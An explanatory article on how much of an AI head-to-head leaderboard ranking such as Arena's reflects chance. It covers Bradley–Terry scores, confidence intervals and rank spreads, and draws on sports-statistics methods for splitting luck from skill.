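# How much of an AI leaderboard ranking is luck: separating chance from capability in head-to-head evaluations

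## What a head-to-head leaderboard measures, and what counts as luck

A head-to-head leaderboard ranks AI models by comparing their responses in pairs. Two models respond to the same request, a judge (usually a member of the public) picks the better response, and a statistical model turns many thousands of these picks into one score per AI model. The best-known example is Arena, a public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Chance affects every pick, and therefore every score and ranking. Statisticians who study sports and board games face the same problem with league tables and have developed ways to separate luck from skill.

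On 18 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its text leaderboard with 1,526 points and Google's Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,521. The leaderboard covered 422 models and more than nine million votes. By 22 November, after about 50,000 more votes, the scores were 1,527 and 1,520. In the category for software questions, the lead that day was one point, 1,549 to 1,548. If Arena discarded all the votes and started again with the same models and the same public, but with new prompts, answers and pairings, would Carbon still finish first?

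Comparing the leaderboard on the two dates does not settle the question. The later version includes nearly all the votes from the earlier one, so most scores had little room to change. Gemini 4 Neon's score did fall, from 1,518 to 1,512, which put it level with Meta's Muse Wonder, previously seven points behind. But Gemini's label also changed from "High" to "xHigh", a setting for how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Each entry on the leaderboard is a model with particular settings, so the two scores may belong to different entries.

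### From a battle to a score

A head-to-head leaderboard is built from battles, each a comparison of two entries on the same prompt. On Arena, visitors type whatever prompt they like. Two anonymous models respond, the visitor votes for the response they prefer, and only then does the site show the names, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). A visitor who cannot decide may keep chatting with both models, or press "tie" or "both are bad", according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the platform. Votes cast after the names appear do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and the site draws a new pair after every vote. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

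A plain win rate would summarise these votes badly, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entry one number, its strength, and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two strengths. If entry A has strength a and entry B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the idea to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. They also give a form that is easier to picture, in which each entry has a positive weight (e^a for entry A) and its chance of winning is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. An entry with weight 3 has a three in four chance of beating an entry with weight 1.

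A computer estimates the strengths by finding the numbers that make the full set of recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong entry then counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two entries that never met can still be compared through shared opponents. The formula doesn't cover ties, but Chiang and colleagues allow the recorded result to take any value between 0 and 1, so a tie can count as half a win for each side.

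Because only differences matter, adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, and a score of 1,527 means nothing by itself. Arena converts strengths to a chess-like scale on which 400 points mean ten-to-one odds. In practice this means multiplying each strength by about 173.7 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adding a constant. On that scale the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

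| Gap in Arena score | Chance that the higher entry wins | Average wins in 1,000 battles without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 51.4% | 514 |
| 50 points | 57.1% | 571 |
| 100 points | 64.0% | 640 |
| 400 points | 90.9% | 909 |

Carbon's five-point lead over Argon on 18 November corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.7%. If that were the true gap and the two models met 1,000 times without a tie, Carbon would win 507 battles on average, but Argon would still win most of the battles in nearly a third of such series.

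Arena at first used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that scores from such running updates never settle on the true strengths, while scores from a single fit to all the votes do, provided that true strengths exist. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) dates Arena's switch to the single-fit method, Bradley–Terry, to December 2023. It also reports that, in tests on two sets of crowdsourced votes, Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. New models always have fewer comparisons than established ones. Arena's remedy, which it improved in July 2025, is to weight each battle in inverse proportion to how often battles of that kind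 occur. This makes the scores more uncertain, as Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) acknowledges.

### How far a score can move by chance

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how precise the estimate is. Arena uses 95% intervals, which means that if it repeated the whole vote many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the score that an endless supply of votes would produce.

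Nobody can repeat the vote, so until July 2025 Arena simulated repeats with a method called the bootstrap. The method draws votes at random from the full set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new list is as long as the original. Some votes appear two or three times, and a little over a third don't appear at all. The method computes every model's score from this list, then repeats the process hundreds of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of a model's scores is roughly its confidence interval. Arena has since replaced the resampling with a kind of formula that Chiang and colleagues had already favoured in their paper. When Arena compared the two methods, the intervals were nearly the same, and the formula needed a fraction of the computing.

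The figure after the ± sign on the board is half the width of the interval, or 1.96 standard errors. For example, in the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's boards, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1,124.07 with a variance of 10.85. The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.29, and the margin is 1.96 times that, or about 6.5 points.

The interval's width depends mostly on the number of votes. In a version of the text board from 18 November 2026 that leaves out ties, Arena gave the first entry 1,550 ± 13 from 3,309 votes and the second 1,547 ± 7 from 15,792. The second entry's range, 1,540 to 1,554, lies inside the first entry's, 1,537 to 1,563. Further down, an entry with 595 votes had a margin of ± 33, and one with 115,102 votes had ± 3. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes.

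These intervals cover sampling error, the amount by which a score would vary if the site drew a fresh set of battles, but not the effect of habits that all voters share. If visitors tend to reward long answers, that preference will appear in the original votes and in every resampled list, so the bootstrap will produce a narrow interval around a score that partly reflects length.

### Luck as whatever the name does not predict

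In *Ludometrics*, a paper on measuring luck in games, Gilbert and Wells (2018) reject the view that luck is only what lies outside any player's control, such as cards, weather or the draw. One reason is that the view is hard to apply. In most real games players decide what to do with the cards they get, so isolating the effect of the cards would take a detailed model of both the cards and the players' choices. The other reason is that the view defines luck too narrowly. It makes Rock Paper Scissors as free of luck as chess, because the game uses no dice or cards, yet novices often beat experienced players at it and a win is very weak evidence of ability.

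Gilbert and Wells propose an alternative that needs only a record of who played and who won. They define luck as the part of a result that the competitor's identity does not predict, whatever its cause, and skill as the part that would recur if the comparisons were run again under the same conditions. In their chess example, a player rated 1300 has about a 20% chance against a random opponent and a player rated 2000 about 95%, so knowing only the player's name helps a lot in predicting the result. They build two measures on this definition, one from information theory and one Bayesian.

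A blunder can be partly luck even though the player is the one who makes it. To show why, Gilbert and Wells borrow an example from the 2012 book *Characteristics of Games* by Elias and colleagues, an imaginary game called Guess the Digit of Pi. One player picks an eight-digit number, and the other has ten seconds to name the digit of π at that position. The game has no dice or hidden moves, but the second player can still only guess. How often a player blunders is still part of its skill. If an AI model botches one task in five, it will lose votes at a steady rate that reflects its skill, though which visitors get the botched answers is a matter of luck.

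The broad definition is more workable for AI leaderboards, since outsiders can see names and votes but rarely why a response came out as it did. Under this definition, a result can count as luck even when it has a good explanation. If a model is better at verse than at code and a visitor happens to ask for a sonnet, the win counts as luck because it is explained by the prompt rather than the model's name. Skill, meanwhile, means skill at winning votes. If visitors reliably prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a model that writes confidently has skill in this sense, so a leaderboard could be almost free of luck and still be a poor guide to what models can do.

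### Four kinds of luck, in games and in battles

*Characteristics of Games* lists three sources of luck, and Gilbert and Wells add matchmaking as a fourth. All four have some counterpart in a battle between AI models, though some correspond more closely than others.

Physical randomisers, such as dice, cards and spinners, have a close counterpart in how language models write. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and usually draws each one at random from a list of probabilities, so it can give a good answer to a prompt and then a poor one to the same prompt. An answer's position on the screen can also matter. Arena found a bias towards the left-hand answer in battles that it began inserting into ordinary chats in March 2026, and it added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to account for this.

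Rock Paper Scissors is unpredictable because each player chooses before seeing the other's move. Two models in a battle also answer without seeing each other's response. One may write three sentences and the other three pages, and a short answer that beats a padded one might have lost to a thorough one. The comparison is loose, because models do not vary their style from prompt to prompt to keep an opponent guessing, whereas the best strategy in theory for Rock Paper Scissors is to pick each symbol a third of the time.

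Fluctuating performance includes a chess player overlooking a move or a tennis player tripping. Similarly, a model may take a wrong turn early in a long calculation on one attempt and avoid it on the next, or guess at an obscure fact much as people guess at digits of π. Much of this variation comes from sampling tokens at random, so for AI models this kind of luck is hard to separate from the luck of the dice. Unlike most board games, a battle also has a judge. One visitor may check the calculation, while another is in a hurry and votes on first impressions. The list of sources doesn't include voters, but the definition of luck covers them because the names of the two models don't predict who will vote.

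Matchmaking introduces luck because a model's results depend partly on which opponents it faces. Gilbert and Wells imagine Rock Paper Scissors players who fix their moves before they know their opponents. The players no longer act randomly, but each result depends entirely on whom they happen to face. On Arena, the site chooses the matchups. Its policy requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available, and public models typically have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments. The Bradley–Terry fit removes much of this luck from the scores because it adjusts for each opponent's strength. Which prompts a model gets is also partly luck, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit doesn't correct for prompts that happen to suit a model.

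### One vote, one score, one rank

How much of a leaderboard result is luck depends on the kind of result. On the same leaderboard, luck can account for nearly all of a single vote, very little of a score built from thousands of votes, and a great deal of a rank.

On the board of 22 November, the first entry had 1,527 points and the fifteenth had 1,493. By the formula, the first would win 54.9% of battles between them, so picking the higher-rated model would predict a single vote only slightly better than a coin toss. Closer pairs near the top are even harder to predict. A larger gap gives the higher-rated model a bigger advantage but never guarantees a win. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points, should still win more than a fifth of its battles against Carbon.

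A score combines thousands of such votes. Chance effects in individual votes largely cancel out, while a small real advantage shows up consistently across batches. That is why most entries on the board without ties have margins of error of 3 to 15 points, although scores range from 1,550 to below 1,200. Nearly all of the difference between scores near the top and bottom would reappear if the votes were collected again.

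Ranks come from the same scores but don't show how far apart those scores are. Chiang and colleagues define a model's rank as one plus the number of models with a higher true score, so each higher-scoring model pushes it down one place, whether the lead is half a point or fifty. Small errors in score therefore have large effects on rank where scores are close. On the board without ties, 19 entries had scores between 1,480 and 1,489, and seven of them had exactly 1,484. An error of five points, which is within the stated margin of all seven, is enough to lift one of them from around 40th place to the low thirties, and its neighbours' scores contain errors too. Arena gives every entry a separate place even when scores are this close, but it also shows a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. The entry in 43rd place had a spread from 24th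 to 58th.

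## Splitting the spread of results into skill and luck

Sports statisticians estimate the role of luck from the results of a whole league, because one team's record isn't enough to separate luck from skill. A team that wins 50 of its 82 games may be a good team or an average team that had a lucky year. But across a league, chance alone would spread the teams' records by a predictable amount, and statisticians attribute any spread beyond that to skill.

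### Why the variances add

The reasoning comes from true-score theory, which psychologists developed to interpret test results. It treats every result as a sum:

observed result = skill + luck

Nobody can see the two parts separately, but anyone can measure how much results vary between competitors. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the results themselves. When two quantities are independent, the variance of their sum equals the sum of their variances. So if good teams are no luckier than bad ones,

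variance of results = variance of skill + variance of luck

The first term comes from the league table. The luck term is the variance we would expect in a league of equal teams, where every game is a coin toss. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the mean is 0.5 and every result is 0.5 away from it, so the variance of one game is 0.5², or 0.25. Averaging over g independent games divides the variance by g, so the luck variance of a win rate is 0.25/g.

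In *Which Great Teams Were Just Lucky?*, Birnbaum (2005) imagines the New York Yankees playing a 162-game baseball season against a clone of themselves. Each side would win 81 games on average. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.039 in win rate, or about 6.4 wins, so a record of 87–75 would not be unusual.

Real teams are not equal, so 0.25 is slightly too high. A team that wins 60% of its games has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 per game, which is 96% of 0.25, so the error is small in most leagues. For a competitor that wins 90% of the time, the variance is 0.09, and the approximation fails.

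### The procedure, and an invented league

Tom Tango, a baseball analyst, was the first to tackle the problem this way, according to *Some Sports Have All the Luck*, and the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin brought it wider attention. Mauboussin's 2012 book *The Success Equation* uses it to compare professional sports. The steps are:

1. Calculate each team's win rate, then the variance of those win rates across the league.
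2. Divide 0.25 by the number of games each team played. This is the luck variance.
3. Divide the luck variance by the observed variance to get the luck share.
4. Subtract the luck variance from the observed variance to get the skill variance.

Gilbert and Wells print the luck term as .25n, where n is the number of games, but it should be 0.25/n. Multiplying by n gives the variance of the number of wins, not of the win rate. For 82 games that would be 20.5, an impossible variance for win rates, which all lie between 0 and 1.

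In an invented league of 30 teams that play 82 games each, win rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. The observed variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. The luck variance is 0.25/82, or 0.00305, so luck accounts for 13.6% of the observed variance. The remaining 0.01945 is skill variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.139. Because variances add but standard deviations do not, removing all the luck would reduce the standard deviation of win rates only from 0.150 to 0.139, even though luck on its own has a standard deviation of 0.055.

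The invented league is close to a real one. *Quantifying Skill in Sports with True Score Theory* (2024), a blog post that applies the procedure to public data, puts the luck share at 13.4% for the NBA, 26.8% for Premier League soccer and 34.4% for Major League Baseball. Its 5.6% figure for tennis isn't comparable because it uses lifetime win rates, and a career contains far more matches than a season.

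The 13.6% luck share is uncertain because it comes from only 30 teams. If the teams are a sample from a larger population whose win rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for that share is about 7.5% to 21%.

### How far to trust one record

The same variances show how to estimate a single team's skill. Before looking at the team's results, the best guess is the league average, 0.5, and the typical squared error of that guess is the skill variance. The team's own win rate is a second estimate, with a squared error of 0.25/g. The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its squared error. This gives weights of g for the record and K for the average, where

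K = 0.25 / skill variance

In the invented league K is 0.25/0.01945, or about 13, so the calculation amounts to adding 13 imaginary games to every record, half of them wins. A team that finished 60–22 has a win rate of 0.732, but its estimated skill is 66.5 wins in 95 games, or 0.700. This adjustment, called shrinkage, moves the estimate 13.6% of the way back to the average, a fraction equal to the luck share.

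K stays the same however many games a team has played. A team that starts the season 7–1 also gets 13 imaginary games, and its estimate falls from 0.875 to 0.643. The adjustment is much larger because luck accounts for much more of the spread in records after only eight games. The luck share after g games is K/(g + K), so K is also the number of games at which luck and skill contribute equally.

Tango's figure for baseball is 74 games, split into 37 wins and 37 losses. Adding them turns a 100–62 record into 137–99, an estimated win rate of .581, or about 94 wins over a season. Birnbaum doubted that the same 74 games could be right after both 8 games and 162, but when he worked through the algebra, the number of games played cancelled out. *Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes the derivation and identifies the method as a simple form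 of hierarchical Bayesian modelling, in which the spread of the whole group informs the estimate for each member. A reader adds that insurance actuaries use the same formula to decide how much weight to give one customer's claims history.

Shrinkage also implies that competitors who stand out in one set of results should, on average, be closer to the mean in the next, because their skill carries over but their luck does not. This is called regression to the mean. Stigler and Stigler's *Luck and Skill in Tournament Golf* applies it to Greg Norman, who led the 1996 Masters by six strokes after three of the four rounds and lost by five. Norman took 132 strokes over the first two rounds, when the average was 147.8. With unchanged skill and average luck, his expected total for the last two rounds was about 142.5, which would still have won. He took 149. Regression explains part of the collapse,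 and the remaining 6.5 strokes are about one and a half standard deviations of luck, which suggests choking but falls well short of proving it.

### The skill coefficient in 1,503 seasons

Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, applied the decomposition to 198 leagues in 84 countries, covering 1,503 seasons of basketball, volleyball, soccer and handball. Their skill coefficient is one minus the luck share (the luck variance divided by the observed variance).

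For the luck term, they counted how often the home side won, drew and lost in each season, and gave every team those same chances. This is more careful than a coin toss because it allows for home advantage and for soccer's three points for a win and one for a draw. They included only leagues in which every team plays every other at least twice. They then simulated each season many times with equal teams. If the real coefficient fell within the middle 95% of the simulated ones, they classed the season as compatible with pure luck.

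No basketball season and fewer than 1% of volleyball seasons fell in that range, compared with 7% in soccer and 18% in handball. Aoki and colleagues suggest that the number of scoring events explains these differences. A soccer match in their data averages 2.62 goals, so one lucky goal can decide it, whereas one lucky basket rarely decides a basketball game. A season within the range expected from chance may still contain real differences in skill if they are too small to detect in the number of games played.

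A high coefficient can come from a few exceptional teams. To test for this, Aoki and colleagues removed the team furthest from the average, recalculated, and repeated until the rest of the league looked random. In Spain's top soccer division, they had to remove an average of 3.2 of the 20 teams. Real Madrid was among them in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine. Across soccer leagues they removed an average of 19% of teams, compared with 50% in basketball. The test somewhat exaggerates how equal the remaining teams are, because removing the extremes narrows the spread of any table, even one produced by luck, and leaves fewer games in which to detect a difference.

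One of their results is hard to reconcile with the simple formula. They put the NBA's coefficient above 0.95 in every season, which means a luck share under 5%. Over 82 games, that would require win rates to have a standard deviation of about 0.25, but the blog's NBA figure implies a standard deviation of about 0.15 and a coefficient near 0.87. Home advantage can't account for the gap, because it lowers the luck variance by only 4% if home teams win 60% of games.

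### Comparing two halves of a season

The methods so far calculate luck from an assumption about what equal teams would do. In *Luck and the Law*, Getty, Li and colleagues (2018) instead measured it from the results of fantasy sports, in which people assemble imaginary teams of real athletes and score points from the athletes' performances. In the United States, the legal status of these contests often depends on whether skill or chance matters more. FanDuel, which runs such contests and so had an interest in the answer, supplied the data and part of the funding but had no editorial control.

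For each player, Getty and colleagues compared the win rate in the first half of the season with the win rate in the second. On a graph of one against the other, pure luck would produce a round cloud of points, and pure skill would put everyone on the diagonal line where the two halves are equal. Their metric is

R* = 1 − B/A

where A is the variance along the diagonal and B is the variance across it. B comes from the difference between a player's two halves, so steady skill cancels out and only luck remains. A contains both. If everyone plays the same number of games and skill doesn't change, R* works out to one minus the luck share for the full season. In the invented league it would be about 0.86.

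Many fantasy players quit after a run of losses, so their last few games understated their ability. Getty and colleagues reduced this bias by deleting each player's final five games. With that correction, R* passed one half for people who had played at least about 5 games of fantasy basketball, 20 of baseball, 25 of football or 40 of hockey. In a separate test, which also indicated skill, real players' line-ups beat random line-ups that met the same budget rules 62% to 95% of the time, depending on the sport and on how the random line-ups were drawn.

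When Getty and colleagues applied R* to the professional leagues, basketball was towards the skill end and hockey towards the luck end, as they expected. American football was also well towards the skill end, despite a season of only 16 games, and they had no explanation for this.

### The paradox of skill

The share of the spread in results that comes from luck depends on how much competitors differ in skill, not on how good they are. Stigler and Stigler illustrate this with a tournament of 156 clones of the best golfer in the world. Every entrant would play superbly, and luck alone would decide the winner. If one ordinary golfer joined the field, the difference in skill would be obvious.

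Real tournaments somewhat resemble a tournament between clones. Stigler and Stigler estimated the variances of skill and luck in 108 major championships. To simulate a typical men's event, they used median per-round variances of 2.50 for skill and 8.13 for luck. Luck then accounts for 76% of the variance in one round. Over four rounds, a player's skill stays the same while luck partly cancels out, so luck's share drops to 45%. Even so, the best player would win only about 16% of the time.

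As competitors improve, luck matters more, a pattern Mauboussin calls the paradox of skill. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he traces the idea to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wondered why no major-league baseball player had hit .400 over a season since Ted Williams in 1941. Gould argued that wider recruitment and better coaching had raised the general standard and brought players closer together, so nobody stood so far above the rest. The men's Olympic marathon shows the same narrowing. Between 1932 and 2008, the winning time fell by about 25 minutes and the gap between first and twentieth place shrank from 40 minutes to 9, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (2012).

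The luck share rises because the teams become closer in skill, not because they improve. If every team got better by the same amount, each would win as often as before. Halving the standard deviation of skill in the invented league, with the same 82 games, would raise the luck share from 14% to 39%. Similarly, luck could account for more of the spread in a leaderboard's results even as every AI model on it improved, if the gaps between the models narrowed.

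### Unequal schedules and seasons

A win rate doesn't account for how strong the opponents were. Gilbert and Wells object to the method for this reason, and the problem is common in professional sport. The NFL, for instance, gives teams that finished high in their division some harder opponents the next year, which pulls win rates towards 50% and makes the teams look closer in skill than they are.

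In *How often does the best team win?*, Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) used betting odds instead of win rates. The odds on one baseball game implied chances of 55.9% for the Chicago Cubs and 46.1% for the Arizona Diamondbacks. These add up to 102% because the bookmaker keeps a margin, so Lopez and colleagues rescaled them to 54.8% and 45.2%. A probability carries more information than a win or loss, and over about ten years of games the implied probabilities matched how often home teams won. Lopez and colleagues used these probabilities to estimate each team's strength week by week, allowing for home advantage, and then simulated games between randomly chosen teams on neutral ground.

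The median chance that the better team wins was 67% in the NBA, 64% in the NFL, 57% in the NHL and 56% in Major League Baseball. A 16-team baseball tournament would need a series of about 75 games in each round to favour the best teams as strongly as the NBA playoffs do.

These figures describe a single game, whereas luck shares describe a season, and seasons differ greatly in length. The formula K/(g + K) can make them comparable. The last column below shows the result for the blog's figures if every team played 82 games.

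| League | Games in a season | Luck share over the season | Luck share over 82 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA basketball | 82 | 13% | 13% |
| Premier League soccer | 38 | 27% | 15% |
| Major League Baseball | 162 | 34% | 51% |

Soccer moves almost level with basketball, although its figure is rough because the coin-toss formula doesn't account for draws. Baseball's long season had obscured how unpredictable its games are. A long season can also make up for unpredictable games. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) estimates that the strongest team has a 31% chance of finishing with the best record in baseball and a 30% chance in the NFL, even though baseball teams play ten times as many games.

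The formula agrees with a published analysis of hockey. The Maclean's article *Randumbness?* reports that the spread of NHL standings narrowed after the league abolished ties, and that Birnbaum calculated it then took 73 games to learn as much about the teams as 36 games had revealed before. With K at 73, the formula puts the luck share at 47% over 82 games and 60% over 48. The article concludes that luck was almost as important as ability over a full season, and more important in the 48-game season that followed a labour dispute.

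### Skill that changes during the season

A team's skill changes as players get injured or traded, but true-score theory treats it as fixed. Lopez and colleagues found that in the NBA, the typical week-to-week change in a team's strength was about a quarter of the overall spread between teams. In baseball it was about a seventh.

If players' skill changes during a season, the method of Getty and colleagues would make that season appear luckier than the Tango and Mauboussin procedure would. The Getty method compares two halves of the season, so a player who improved between them would add to B, the term meant to contain only luck. The Tango and Mauboussin procedure uses the whole season's win rate, so it measures differences in average skill and ignores changes along the way. Such changes also make shrinkage less accurate as a forecast, because shrinkage gives a win in the first week as much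 weight as one in the last.

### When the skill variance comes out negative

Subtracting the luck variance from the observed variance sometimes gives a negative number. The lowest skill coefficient that Aoki and colleagues found was −1.93, for Algeria's top soccer division in 2014–15. The variance of the final points that season was only about a third of what equal teams would produce by chance. With four rounds left, all 16 teams could still win the title.

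An estimate of skill variance can be negative even though the true variance cannot. In a league of equal teams, the observed variance would fall below its expected value about half the time, making the estimate negative. Chance is a weak explanation for the Algerian case, though, because 16 equal teams would finish so close together in roughly one season in a hundred, or fewer. Aoki and colleagues mention collusion and some mechanism that offsets earlier results as general possibilities. They also note that the season was interrupted after a projectile thrown from the stands killed a player, but they do not claim that this explains the figure.

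The common remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero. Stigler and Stigler, whose fitting method doesn't allow negative variances, got an estimate of exactly zero for the British Opens of 2008 and 2013, which also had unusually high luck variances. They suspect the weather was responsible. If the wind rises at midday, everyone who starts late scores worse, and their model counts the difference as luck. An estimate of zero makes K infinite, so shrinkage would rate every golfer in the field as equally good.

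## Measuring luck across a population of players

The variance methods suit a league, where teams play about the same number of games against mostly the same opponents. In online games, some people play thousands of matches and others play two, and matchmaking software keeps strong players away from weak ones. Gilbert and Wells designed two measures of luck for such records. Both describe a single match rather than a season and depend on how much the players in a population differ in their chances of winning.

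### The uncertainty that a name removes

The first measure comes from information theory, which counts uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty and a foregone conclusion has none. For a player who wins with probability p, the uncertainty, called entropy, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is the average surprise of a result. A result with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a one-in-two event carries one bit and a one-in-four event carries two. If a player has a 75% chance of winning, a win carries 0.415 bits and a loss carries 2, so the average weighted by probability is 0.811 bits. Entropy falls slowly as the odds move away from even, to 0.971 bits at 60% and 0.469 bits at 90%.

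In a two-player game without ties, a player picked at random has a 50% chance of winning, so the entropy of the result is one bit. Learning the player's name replaces that 50% with the player's own win rate, which on average lowers the entropy. The average reduction is the mutual information between player and outcome. Gilbert and Wells define

skill's share = mutual information / entropy of the outcome

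luck = 1 − skill's share

In a game with ties, such as chess, the entropy of the outcome can exceed one bit, and dividing by that entropy keeps the measure between 0 and 1.

### An example with four players

Suppose four players have Bradley–Terry weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1. Each player has a 75% chance of beating the player one place below and a 90% chance of beating the player two places below, and the first has a 96.4% chance of beating the last. The win rates below assume that each player is equally likely to meet any of the other three.

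| Player | Weight | Win rate | Entropy of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 87.1% | 0.554 bits |
| B | 9 | 63.3% | 0.948 bits |
| C | 3 | 36.7% | 0.948 bits |
| D | 1 | 12.9% | 0.554 bits |

The average entropy in the last column is 0.751 bits. The entropy is 1 bit before we know the player's name, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.751 = 0.249 bits. Skill's share is therefore 25% and luck's is 75%.

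Luck is this high for such unequal players partly because of matchmaking. If the stronger player won every match, B would win only two matches in three, because one opponent in three would be A. Luck in that game would be 0.46, all of it from matchmaking. In a large population where the stronger player always wins, the middle-ranked player wins half the time, and luck can't fall below about 0.72. In practice, the scale for head-to-head games with many players therefore runs from about 0.72 to 1.

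### Random opponents and population dependence

The measure assumes that opponents are drawn uniformly at random from the population, although real opponents rarely are. If A, B, C and D met only their nearest neighbours in strength, B and C would each win exactly half their matches and luck would rise from 0.75 to 0.91, with no change in the game or in anyone's ability. Video-game matchmakers aim to give every player a win rate near 50%. Judged on those win rates alone, every game would look like pure luck, even though a professional would still easily beat a novice. Gilbert and Wells therefore define luck by how players would do against random opponents. When the data come from uneven pairings, they first estimate each player's skill and then use it to calculate those results.

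A comparison within fencing shows how much the pairings can matter. In *Hierarchy and ranking in pairwise sports contests*, Asztalos, Balázs and colleagues (2025) analysed the two phases of men's sabre tournaments separately. Fencers first compete in pools of five to seven, where everyone meets everyone else, and then in knockout rounds, where each loser is eliminated. The researchers drew each phase as a network with an arrow from the winner of each bout to the loser, and compared it with random networks of the same size. The pools were more clearly hierarchical, relative to the random networks, than the knockout rounds were. Some of that difference may come from who was competing rather than the format, since the knockout rounds leave out fencers who did badly in the pools.

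The choice of players matters as much as the pairings. Luck is 0.81 between B and C alone and 0.22 between A and D alone, though all four play the same game. Measured luck thus depends on which competitors the data include as well as on the contest, an effect called population dependence. Gilbert and Wells regard it as unavoidable, and point out that amateur chess could be luckier than amateur Go while professional chess was less lucky than professional Go. A fair comparison of two games needs players with a similar range of expertise in each.

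### Luck as uneven performance

The second measure looks behind the result, at how well each side plays. It assumes that every player has a fixed skill, and that a player's performance on the day is that skill plus random noise with a bell-curve distribution. The better performance wins, and if the two are close enough the match is a tie. Because nobody observes performances directly, the unit of measurement is arbitrary, and Gilbert and Wells choose it so that the noise has a variance of 1. Then

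luck = 1 / (1 + variance of skill)

This measure is defined like the luck share in the last section, but for hidden performances instead of win rates. If skill varies as much between players as one player's performance does between matches, luck is 0.5. A player whose skill is one unit higher than the opponent's wins 76% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model works the same way, but its noise has a slightly different distribution.

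The formula has no terms for wins, losses or ties, so it can compare a two-player game with a five-player one. Its weakness is that it needs a single skill number for each player. The entropy measure needs only each player's chance of each outcome, and in principle it works even when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Two ways to fit the model

Gilbert and Wells estimate skill in two ways. The first is to find the set of skills that makes the recorded results most probable, as a Bradley–Terry fit does. This can fail when a player has few matches. If a player has won both of their only two matches, raising their estimated skill always makes the record more probable, so the best estimate is infinite. One infinite skill makes the variance of skill infinite and luck zero.

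To prevent this, Gilbert and Wells subtract a penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the squared skills, from the logarithm of the probability. The penalty on an extreme estimate then outweighs the improvement in fit. The penalty changes little for a team with 82 or 162 games, but it largely determines the estimate for a player with three. Many players in their chess and Go data have few games, so the estimate of luck depends on the λ the analyst picks, as it does for the NFL's 16-game season. Gilbert and Wells considered choosing λ by testing how well the model predicted matches left out of the fit with each value, but the best value changed with the number of groups they split the data into, and this approach gives no straightforward margin of error.

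Their second method estimates the spread of skill directly, using a hierarchical Bayesian model in which players' skills come from a bell curve of unknown variance. As with shrinkage, a player with two wins and no losses gets a skill estimate only moderately above average.

No simple formula gives the answer, so they use Gibbs sampling, which replaces one hard calculation with a cycle of easy random draws:

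1. For every match, draw a difference in performance that agrees with the recorded result, given the current skills.
2. Draw a new set of skills, given those performance differences.
3. Draw a new variance of skill, given those skills.
4. Draw a new threshold for ties, given the number of ties and the new variance.

After enough cycles, the draws settle into the range of values the data support. For chess and Go, Gilbert and Wells discarded the first 100 cycles and kept the next 250. The average of the kept draws is the estimate, and their spread measures its uncertainty.

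A Bayesian model also needs a prior, a starting assumption about the unknown variance. The prior in this model has a mean of 1, which corresponds to equal parts skill and luck. It hardly matters with thousands of players, but with 30 teams it keeps the estimated variance of skill above about 0.06, so luck could not come out above roughly 0.94 even if the teams were identical.

### Results for four leagues and four games

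Gilbert and Wells applied both methods to the 2015 to 2017 seasons of the NFL, NHL and NBA and to two seasons of Major League Baseball. The table shows each league's lowest and highest season.

| League | Luck, entropy measure | Luck, performance measure (penalised fit) | Luck, performance measure (Bayesian fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFL football | 0.90–0.93 | 0.59–0.72 | 0.62–0.75 |
| NBA basketball | 0.92–0.95 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.68–0.76 |
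| NHL hockey | 0.97–0.98 | 0.89–0.93 | 0.86–0.88 |
| MLB baseball | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The order matches the earlier single-game comparison based on betting odds, except that the NFL and NBA swap places. These two leagues are too close to separate, since each Bayesian estimate has a margin of error of 0.05 to 0.08, and the NFL's penalised figures depend heavily on λ. Mauboussin's method ranked the NFL as a high-luck league because its season is short.

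The Bayesian figure of 0.90 for baseball is probably too low because of the prior. The penalised fit gives 0.95, and Tango's 74 games imply about 0.96 on the same scale.

For games with large numbers of occasional players, Gilbert and Wells relied on the Bayesian fit. It gave 0.59 for Go, from about 42,000 professional games, and 0.64 for chess, from about 65,000 games between top players, so chess had slightly more luck. Ties made up 44% of the chess results. The comparison holds for the games themselves only if the two sets of players cover a similar part of the skill range in each game.

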